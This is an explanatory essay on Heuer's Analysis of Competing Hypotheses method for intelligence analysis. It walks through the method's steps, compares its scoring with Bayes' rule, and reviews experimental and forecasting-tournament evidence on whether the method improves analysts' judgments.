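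The *diagnosticity* of evidence is how far it helps to tell one hypothesis from another. A fever is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness, because many illnesses cause fevers. Similarly, a report can be accurate and fit an analyst's view perfectly, yet give no reason to prefer that view to another. An analyst who considers only one hypothesis cannot notice this.

Heuer also offers some historical support for comparing hypotheses. In 1979, Frank Stech reviewed the literature on intelligence successes and found only three accounts that described the analysts' methods in enough detail to be useful. In all three, American and British analysts studying Germany during the Second World War had tested rival estimates against each other. But because all three cases were successes, they can't show whether analysts who failed had worked differently.

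The book describes simpler tools before ACH. An analyst can question an assumption by imagining that a perfectly reliable source has declared it false, then trying to explain how that could be. The analyst can see a problem from another perspective by playing the part of a foreign leader, or by supposing that an unexpected event has already happened and working backwards to its causes. Heuer also advises writing down the parts of a problem, as Benjamin Franklin did when he listed the reasons for and against a decision in two columns and crossed out those that balanced.

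### Listing the hypotheses and the evidence

The eight steps in Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* let an analyst compare hypotheses on paper instead of in working memory.

Step 1 is to list the possible hypotheses, preferably with a group of analysts from different backgrounds, before judging any of them. This guards against leaving out the right answer. Heuer recommends considering more hypotheses when the uncertainty is greater or more depends on the conclusion, but he thinks more than seven may be unmanageable.

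When analysts shorten the list of hypotheses, they should distinguish disproved ones from unproven ones. A disproved hypothesis has positive evidence against it, while an unproven one lacks evidence in its favor. Heuer advises keeping unproven hypotheses, because analysts who drop them stop looking for evidence that might support them. This matters most when an adversary may be practicing deception, since a well-planned deception leaves little visible evidence.

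Before India's 1998 nuclear tests, US intelligence had reported no indication that India would test in the near term. Heuer says analysts should have asked whether they could realistically expect to see any indication if India was hiding its preparations. Suppose that the initial probability of a test was 50 percent, that concealment would succeed 80 percent of the time, and that there would be no signs if India wasn't planning a test. The absence of signs would then lower the probability of a test only to 44 percent.

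Heuer says ACH would almost certainly have made analysts more aware of this possibility. But analysts may never be able to disprove a deception hypothesis, because skilled deception can explain almost any evidence, including a complete lack of it. Heuer does allow them to reject the hypothesis after a systematic search has found no evidence for it.

Step 2 is to list the evidence and arguments for and against each hypothesis. The list should include the analyst's own assumptions, which might otherwise drive the judgment unexamined. For each hypothesis, the analyst asks what should be visible if it were true and why any of that is missing. This guards against considering only what sources happen to report. For example, an analyst may learn more about an army's intentions from the preparations it has not made than from those it has.

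Step 3 is to draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. The analyst works across one row at a time, marking whether that item of evidence is consistent with each hypothesis, inconsistent with it or irrelevant to it. Heuer considers this perhaps the most important step and the one people are most likely to misunderstand, because they are used to taking one hypothesis and going through all the evidence for it. Working across the rows helps keep analysts from crediting a favorite hypothesis with evidence that fits the others equally well.

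### Will Iraq retaliate?

Heuer's example is a question that arose in 1993, after the United States bombed Iraqi intelligence headquarters. He made up the evidence and the ratings. A plus means the evidence is consistent with the hypothesis, and a minus means it is inconsistent.

| Evidence | H1: Iraq will not retaliate | H2: Iraq will sponsor minor terrorist actions | H3: Iraq is planning a major terrorist attack |
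|---|---|---|---|
| **E1.** Saddam Hussein's public statement that he does not intend to retaliate | + | + | + |
| **E2.** Absence of a terrorist offensive during the 1991 Gulf War | + | + | − |
| **E3.** Assumption that Iraq would not want to provoke another US attack | + | + | − |
| **E4.** Increase in the frequency or length of radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents | − | + | + |
| **E5.** Instructions to Iraqi embassies to increase security | − | + | + |
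| **E6.** Assumption that failure to retaliate would be an unacceptable loss of face for Saddam | − − | + | + |

E1 has no diagnostic value. Saddam might promise restraint and then attack, or threaten an attack that never comes, so Heuer doesn't trust his statement and marks it as consistent with all three hypotheses. E4 is diagnostic because Iraq would be more likely to step up its broadcasts to agents if it were planning something. E4 helps distinguish H1 from the other two hypotheses, but not those two from each other. The double minus for E6 means that it is a very strong argument against H1.

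In step 4, the analyst refines the matrix. The analyst moves undiagnostic evidence such as E1 to a separate list, so that it doesn't make any hypothesis look better supported than it is. The analyst also adds any factor that is influencing the judgment but isn't in the matrix, and rewords, combines or adds hypotheses where necessary. Heuer's three hypotheses would benefit from some of these changes, because Iraq could sponsor minor attacks while planning a major one, or retaliate without terrorism, perhaps by firing on US aircraft over its territory.

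In Step 5, the analyst reads down the columns instead, judging one hypothesis at a time against all the evidence. Heuer says the hypothesis with the fewest minuses is probably the most likely. He gives pluses much less weight because it is easy to make a long list of evidence consistent with any reasonable hypothesis. This focus on minuses is the method's main protection against confirmation bias. In the example, H2 (minor terrorist actions) has no minuses, so it comes out as most likely. H3 has two minuses, and H1 (no retaliation) comes out as least likely, with two single minuses and a double one.

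Step 6 is to find the few items the conclusion depends on most and ask what would follow if they were wrong. This guards against relying on an unchecked assumption. In the example, the critical item is E6, which Heuer calls a *linchpin* assumption. The conclusion that Iraq will retaliate in some way depends on it, but it is a guess about Saddam's pride rather than an observation.

Heuer says he will question several of the judgments in the matrix later, but the chapter doesn't come back to them. Without E6, H1 and H3 would tie at two minuses each. E5 is doubtful too, since a country that has just been bombed might tighten security at its embassies whether or not it planned to retaliate. If E5 is also consistent with H1, only the radio broadcasts count against H1, and H1 (no retaliation) ranks ahead of H3 (a major attack). In step 6, the analyst also considers whether the other government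 knows about a source and could manipulate it. If Iraq knew that the United States was listening, it could have increased its broadcasts as a bluff.

H2 would still have no minuses after all these changes, partly because it is vague. "Minor terrorist actions" are mild enough to fit the evidence of Iraqi caution and hostile enough to fit the evidence of Iraqi anger. Counting inconsistencies tends to favor hypotheses like this one because they rule out very little.

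Step 7 is to report how likely all the hypotheses are and explain why some are less likely than others, so that policymakers don't prepare for only one outcome. Heuer notes that "probably true" could mean anything from 55 to 85 percent, which leaves a considerable chance that something else will happen. He admits that analysts often dislike discussing alternatives, because it makes a paper longer and less persuasive, and a reader may seize on one they rejected.

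In step 8, the analyst says in advance which events would significantly change the judgment. This makes those events harder to explain away if they happen.

Heuer says that the procedure improves the odds of getting the right answer but doesn't guarantee it, and that analysts commonly end up less confident than they were. The finished matrix also records their reasoning, so a colleague who disagrees can point to the rating in dispute. Heuer thinks that analysts with enough practice can absorb the main ideas and keep the full eight steps for highly controversial questions.

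### Counting minuses and Bayes' rule

Heuer's preference for inconsistent evidence comes from a principle of scientific method. No number of consistent observations can prove a hypothesis, because they may also be consistent with its rivals, but a single incompatible observation can disprove it. Disproof works this way in Wason's task, where a sequence either fits the rule or doesn't. In intelligence work, as Heuer acknowledges, inconsistent evidence usually makes a hypothesis unlikely rather than impossible. He says this weakens the conclusions analysts can draw by elimination but doesn't justify trying to confirm a favorite hypothesis.

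He is right about that, but the concession also undermines the case for counting only the minuses. When evidence is a matter of probability, what matters is the likelihood ratio. If a report is ten times as likely under H1 as under H2, it supports H1 exactly as strongly as it counts against H2. *Bayes' rule*, the standard formula for revising probabilities, combines such reports by multiplication:

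odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × the likelihood ratio of each item

The items must be independent, meaning that if we knew which hypothesis was true, learning one item wouldn't make another more or less likely. The two examples below assume this and start from even odds between H1 and H2.

Suppose three reports each have a probability of 0.4 if H1 is true and 0.5 if H2 is true. The likelihood ratio of each is 0.8, which counts slightly against H1. A fourth report has a probability of 0.5 under H1 and only 0.05 under H2, a ratio of 10 in favor of H1. An analyst who gives a minus to whichever hypothesis makes a report less likely will give H1 three minuses and H2 one, so H2 looks better. Giving H2 a double minus for the strong report doesn't change the order. But the odds are 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 10, or about 5.1 to 1 in favor of H1, which is a probability of about 84 percent.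 It would take eleven weak reports to outweigh the strong one.

Ignoring the pluses can be just as misleading. Suppose that each of five reports has a probability of 0.9 under H1 and 0.6 under H2. All five are more likely than not under either hypothesis, so an analyst using pluses and minuses would probably mark them as consistent with both and delete them in Step 4. But each report has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so together they have a ratio of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, which would raise the probability of H1 from 50 to about 88 percent.

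Counting minuses ranks the hypotheses correctly when they start out equally likely, all the inconsistent evidence is about equally improbable, and all the consistent evidence is about equally probable.

Heuer calls the count of inconsistent evidence only a rough ranking of the hypotheses, because some evidence matters more than other evidence and a plus or minus can't show degrees of inconsistency. He says analysts may instead fill the cells with numbers, by asking how probable each item of evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. He also insists that analysts make the decision themselves rather than defer to the matrix. In his view, an analyst who disagrees with the result has left something important out of the matrix and should add it.

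Heuer's suggestion about numbers is his best reply, because Bayes' rule requires exactly these probabilities. But the chapter doesn't explain how to combine them, although Heuer does this kind of calculation elsewhere in the book, for the Cambodian fighter example. Leaving the decision to the analyst is less clearly helpful. It lets an analyst keep a good judgment despite a bad count, but it also lets a biased analyst add factors until they get their original answer again, although other people can at least see what the analyst added.

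There are also practical reasons to set weak evidence aside. Few analysts could say with confidence that a report's probability under a hypothesis is 0.6 rather than 0.8. If each of the five reports had a true likelihood ratio of 1.1 instead of 1.5, together they would raise the probability of H1 to only 62 percent. If all five repeated a single source, they would count as no more than one report, which at the original ratio of 1.5 gives 60 percent. More reports of this sort are also easy for an analyst who favors H1 to find and for an adversary to supply.

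### Bayesian versions

Other researchers have noticed the same limits. *Evaluation of a Computer Support Tool for Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (Pirolli, Good and colleagues, 2004) describes a program that scores each hypothesis by its inconsistent evidence alone. The program allows two levels of inconsistency and three weights for evidence, so its scoring is a little finer than a simple count. One weakness the paper lists is that the program cannot provide detailed and accurate probabilities, and one strength is that analysts don't have to supply precise ones. The paper also notes that the method assumes the evidence is independent and exactly one of the hypotheses is true.

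In *Extending Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses Method to Support Complex Decision Analysis* (2005), Valtorta, Huhns and colleagues propose turning the matrix into a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows link the hypotheses to the evidence, with a table of probabilities for each part. The user has to say how likely each hypothesis was to begin with, so base rates enter the calculation directly. In the matrix, an analyst can include a base rate only as another item of evidence. The tables also show how strong each item of evidence is. In an invented case about attacks on Iranian oil facilities, one item that gets a single plus in the matrix has a probability of 0.7 if terrorists bomb a pipeline and 0.01 if they don't, a likelihood ratio of 70.

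A network can also show that items of evidence depend on each other, which a matrix cannot. Valtorta and colleagues consider this especially important for rumors and deception, where several reports may have a common origin. The drawback is that someone has to provide many probabilities. Their proposed conversion starts by giving every plus and minus cell the same probability, so the network does not reflect the analyst's ratings until someone enters better figures. Valtorta and colleagues had not tested the approach in practice.

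Later proposals address different parts of the problem. A patent, *Intelligence analysis method and system using subjective logic*, requires a base rate for every hypothesis. *An evidential model for the analysis of competing hypotheses* uses belief functions, which can leave some belief uncommitted when the evidence is poor, and it weighs the evidence for a hypothesis as well as the evidence against it. Nicholson, Korb and colleagues (2020), in *BARD*, describe a structured way for a group to build a Bayesian network, so that the probabilities don't have to come from one analyst.

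## How the book was taken up and how its method fared in tests

In the book's introduction, Jack Davis recalls that the officials who set up CIA training courses in the 1980s, well before the book came out, based some of their lessons on Heuer's articles. For years, though, analysts could choose whether to use *structured analytic techniques*, step-by-step procedures such as ACH that put an analyst's reasoning on paper so that others can check it. Two failures changed this: the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the mistaken judgment before the 2003 invasion that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

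### Official adoption

Congress responded with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. According to *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), the act made structured techniques mandatory, and most training programs for analysts came to include them. The act's wording is looser, however, and says agencies are to conduct "alternative analysis" as appropriate. The Director of National Intelligence's 2007 analytic standards have a similar qualification.

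The US government's *Tradecraft Primer* (2009) recommended analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) as "a highly effective technique" for handling a lot of data, but Mandel and colleagues point out that it cited no evidence for this. Heuer had already called ACH "proven" in his chapter on it, when hardly anyone had tested it. In 2010 he and Randolph Pherson, another former CIA officer, published a handbook of structured techniques, which many trainers now use.

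The UK Ministry of Defence included ACH in its 2013 handbook, *Quick Wins for Busy Analysts*, but changed the scoring. British analysts score each item of evidence from 0 to 4 by how likely it would be if a hypothesis were true, then add up the scores for each hypothesis. This likelihood is the right thing to assess under Bayes' rule, and using it lets supporting evidence count. But Bayes' rule multiplies probabilities, so adding the scores can still rank the hypotheses incorrectly.

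It is less clear how much analysts use these techniques or what they gain from them. In 2016 Stephen Artner, Richard Girven and James Bruce of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, reported that US agencies did not systematically evaluate the techniques. In a small sample of intelligence publications, those that used structured techniques covered a wider range of outcomes. That may be useful to policymakers, but it doesn't show that the judgments were more accurate. Analysts may also have chosen the techniques for questions that already had several plausible answers. An earlier study found that army intelligence officers resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions.

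Police and business analysts have also adopted structured techniques. There are few documented uses of ACH by people who study AI policy, and few published tests of language models carrying it out.

### The first experiments

Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, ran an early test of ACH for a thesis at the Joint Military Intelligence College. The Federation of American Scientists (2006) reported that he found a significant advantage for the method. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, called the same results mixed, because ACH helped intelligence analysts find the right answer to one problem but not to another.

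Cheikes and colleagues then ran their own experiment. Later researchers usually cite the republished version, Lehner and colleagues (2008). The experimenters asked 24 employees of a research company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts, to explain a 1989 explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS *Iowa*. The possible causes were a crewman ramming the powder bags in too hard, static electricity from friction, and sabotage by the gun captain. Nobody has conclusively established the cause, so the experimenters could select 60 items of evidence that favored ramming and sabotage early on but, in their view, favored friction overall.

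The participants read 15 items of evidence at a time and divided 100 points among the explanations after each batch. Half used ACH and rated the evidence in a matrix as they read it. The others filled in the same matrix only at the end. To measure confirmation bias, the experimenters calculated the correlation between participants' confidence in an explanation and how strongly they thought the next batch supported it.

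People rarely mistook evidence against an explanation for evidence in its favor. Their bias was mostly to give more weight to evidence for what they already believed. The correlation was 0.28 with ACH and 0.36 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among people without intelligence experience, however, it was 0.19 with ACH and 0.77 without. Among the former analysts it was 0.30 with ACH and 0.18 without, a difference that could also be due to chance.

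The benefit for beginners therefore depends on a comparison of seven people with five. The statistical test also treated nine observations from each person as if they were independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. ACH didn't clearly help people give up their first impressions. Both groups still gave ramming the most points on average at the end, although this may be because they disagreed with the experimenters about how strong the evidence was.

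### Fifty British analysts

A better test involved 50 analysts in training at a UK intelligence organization, who had worked as analysts for 14 months on average. Trainers taught ACH to a randomly chosen half in a half-day session, and the experimenters told this group to use it. The other half could work however they liked. Two papers describe this experiment. Mandel and colleagues analyzed the probabilities that the analysts gave, and Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, examined their written work.

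The analysts had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. The Acanda made up 5 percent of the population, the Bango 20 percent, the Conda 30 percent and the Dengo 45 percent. The analysts also received 12 facts about the man, such as the languages he spoke, and learned how common each one was in each tribe. If the facts are independent of one another within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives a 46 percent chance that he was Conda, 31 percent for Dengo, 15 percent for Bango and 8 percent for Acanda.

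| | ACH group | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Average error in the four probabilities | 26 percentage points | 21 percentage points |
| Average total of the four probabilities (should be 100 percent) | 177 percent | 154 percent |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of the facts | 0.68 | 0.17 |
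| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

ACH made the analysts much better at recognizing which facts were useful, which is one of its main aims, but it didn't make their answers more accurate. The difference in average error was small enough to be due to chance, and both groups did only moderately better than random numbers, which would have had an average error of 33 points. Much of the ACH group's error came from giving probabilities that were too high for all four tribes. When Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's figures to total 100 percent, the groups were about equally accurate.

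If all four tribes were equally common, the facts would make the man slightly more likely to be Acanda (36 percent) than Conda (33 percent). Acanda becomes the least likely answer only because the tribe is so small. An analyst who judged the 12 facts perfectly but ignored the tribes' sizes (the base rates) would choose the worst answer. The test seems fair even though ACH doesn't tell analysts to use base rates, because Heuer himself warns against neglecting them and it is reasonable to expect his main procedure to help.

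The experiment is a better test of teaching ACH for half a day than of ACH itself. Only 5 of the 25 trained analysts relied solely on inconsistent evidence, as the method prescribes, while 19 added up the evidence on both sides. Of the untrained analysts, 14 drew a matrix unprompted, with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side. The two groups' methods were therefore more alike than intended, which would make any effect of ACH harder to detect.

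Mandel and colleagues improved the answers more by adjusting the analysts' probabilities afterwards. Making each analyst's probabilities total 100 percent cut the average error by 35 percent, and averaging the adjusted figures of all 50 analysts brought the reduction to 61 percent. Most of the gain from averaging came from smoothing out extreme answers, since averaging random numbers reduced error by a similar amount. But averaging the analysts' figures also improved the ranking of the tribes, which averaging random numbers didn't do.

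### Uncertain evidence and confirmation bias

Real intelligence reports seldom give exact percentages. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) therefore gave 227 Canadian graduates six cases in which a graffiti suspect was either a gang member or a street artist. Each case included a background check with a conclusion such as "likely", and claims from two informants graded for reliability. The cases had no correct answers, so Karvetski and Mandel tested whether people's judgments were consistent.

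ACH didn't help on any of the study's measures. The six cases included three pairs that were identical except that the two hypotheses were swapped. People's probabilities for the two versions differed by 22 percentage points on average with ACH and 18 without it, a small difference on the edge of statistical significance. The ACH group also gave too much weight to worthless evidence. A claim that a participant considered no more reliable than a coin flip still affected the ratings about a third as much as a perfectly reliable one. However, these participants were not skilled users, since they had only a one-slide introduction to ACH and instructions along the way.

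Karvetski and Mandel also describe an experiment in which people estimated probabilities before and after using ACH. Afterwards their estimates were less coherent and no more accurate than those of a control group. Participants also tended to count two perfectly correlated facts as separate evidence, and did so even more when the experimenters made the overlap more obvious. This supports the objection that a matrix cannot show that several reports share a source.

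Heuer designed ACH partly to reduce confirmation bias, so it could be useful even if it doesn't improve probability estimates. The evidence that it reduces this bias is weak too. Martha Whitesmith tested the version of ACH that the UK Cabinet Office teaches, using a scenario based on prewar intelligence about Iraqi weapons. Karvetski and Mandel report that she found no reduction in confirmation bias or in the influence of the order in which people read the evidence. But her experiment had less than an even chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so it can't rule out a modest benefit.

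Maegherman, Ask and colleagues (2020), in *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, gave 191 law students a criminal case with a main suspect. The students could ask 6 questions from a list of 24, half about incriminating and half about exonerating information. Some students had learned about ACH and the others about biases in general. Both groups preferred the exonerating questions, so there was no bias toward guilt for ACH to reduce. Only about a third of the ACH group reported using the matrix.

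Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) tested the layout of the matrix in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*. They showed 161 staff and students at a UK university the same evidence as ordinary text, a standard ACH matrix, or a matrix with the hypotheses down the side and the evidence across the top. Most of those who saw the text or the standard matrix chose the hypothesis favoured by counting only supporting evidence, while most of those who saw the rearranged matrix chose the one favoured by taking account of contrary evidence. Heuer wanted analysts to consider one item of evidence at a time, but people may find it easier to read all the evidence on one hypothesis along a single row.

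In a second study, Dhami and colleagues gave similar problems to 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets. About 66 percent weighed evidence on both sides, 19 percent counted only supporting evidence, and 15 percent counted only contrary evidence, as ACH recommends. Nearly all of those who weighed both sides changed their answer appropriately when the credibility of the evidence changed. Only a third of those who counted only contrary evidence did so, but that group had just nine people.

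Dhami and colleagues conclude that most of the Dutch analysts didn't suffer from confirmation bias. That seems too strong, because the experimenters had already marked every item as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis. In the *Iowa* experiment, bias arose when people rated the evidence themselves. The Dutch analysts also had no previous view to defend. Their results show that most analysts can combine ratings sensibly, but not that they would rate evidence without bias.

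### The case for the defense

In the half-dozen or so published experiments, ACH has done little or nothing overall to improve people's judgments. Mandel or Dhami worked on most of the recent ones, so tests by other researchers would be especially useful. Defenders of ACH can reply that these experiments mostly gave individuals a short list of hypotheses and a fixed set of evidence. Experiments like that couldn't show whether ACH helps analysts think of a hypothesis they would have missed or look for evidence they don't yet have.

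In 2019, Dhami and colleagues answered the complaint about artificial problems by arguing that if ACH doesn't help with a tidy problem, there is no reason to expect it to help with a messy one. This is plausible for the scoring rule, since analysts who can't combine 12 clear facts properly will probably do no better with 100 doubtful ones. It is less convincing for the matrix as a memory aid, because someone with months of reports might need one more than someone with two pages of facts.

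Heuer also thought that a matrix would help colleagues locate their disagreements. In the main experiment on teams, nine groups of three students used a shared version of ACH. Confirmation bias appeared in every group and was stronger when the members started with similar beliefs. This suggests that ACH can't replace a mixture of opinions, but because no team worked without ACH, the experiment doesn't show whether the method made discussion better or worse.

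Another argument for ACH is that it leaves an audit trail. The British experiment gives some reason to doubt this, since 9 of the 25 analysts in the ACH group reached a conclusion that didn't match their final matrix. A reviewer who relied on those matrices would have misunderstood how the analysts decided. But a reviewer who compared the matrix with the conclusion could see the mismatch and ask the analyst to explain it. None of these studies tested whether reviewers catch more mistakes when they have a matrix.

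The experiments also provide little evidence about detecting deception, which was one of Heuer's main concerns. The British analysts were told that the captured man had taken a truth serum, so that they wouldn't have to worry about lies. ACH may help analysts take deception more seriously, but it could also make them too suspicious.

### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments test more directly whether a method improves judgment. Participants give numerical probabilities that events will happen by a certain date, and the organizers score them afterwards. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, which Friedman also used. Events that happen count as 1 and the others as 0, so a forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

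This rule rewards people for stating what they really think. If an event has a true probability *p* and a forecaster states *q*, the expected score is:

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The forecaster controls only the first term on the right, which is zero when *q* equals *p*. Exaggerating a 70 percent chance to 90 percent adds 0.04 to the expected score. A count of minuses in an ACH matrix can't be scored this way unless the analyst turns it into probabilities.

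The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited the volunteers whose calibration Moore and colleagues studied. It gave some of them, chosen at random, an hour of training that drew on much of the same psychology as Heuer's book. The training taught them to start from base rates, consider other perspectives, revise their forecasts as news arrived and review their mistakes. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that this training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent in each of four years, compared with no training.

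The gain is modest, but it is in accuracy on real events, and no experiment has shown such a gain for ACH. It is better evidence for Heuer's general belief that instruction can improve judgment than for his best-known procedure. However, the volunteers practiced for months and saw their scores, while the British analysts used ACH on one problem soon after learning it.

Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock criticized structured techniques more broadly in 2018. They argued that a technique aimed at one bias can push people too far in the opposite direction. For example, Heuer expected ACH to make analysts less confident, which would help overconfident analysts but harm the Canadian analysts who were already underconfident. They also argued that dividing a judgment into many steps gives people more chances to be inconsistent. The British experiment provides some support for this. Only one of the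 25 analysts in the ACH group applied the scoring rule consistently to all the evidence, compared with four of the nine analysts in the other group whose consistency the researchers could assess.

Tournaments are a limited guide to intelligence work because they need questions with a clear answer and a deadline, such as whether a leader will leave office by December. Analysts also have to explain why a government acted as it did, or judge whether a source such as Nosenko is lying, and they may never learn the answer.
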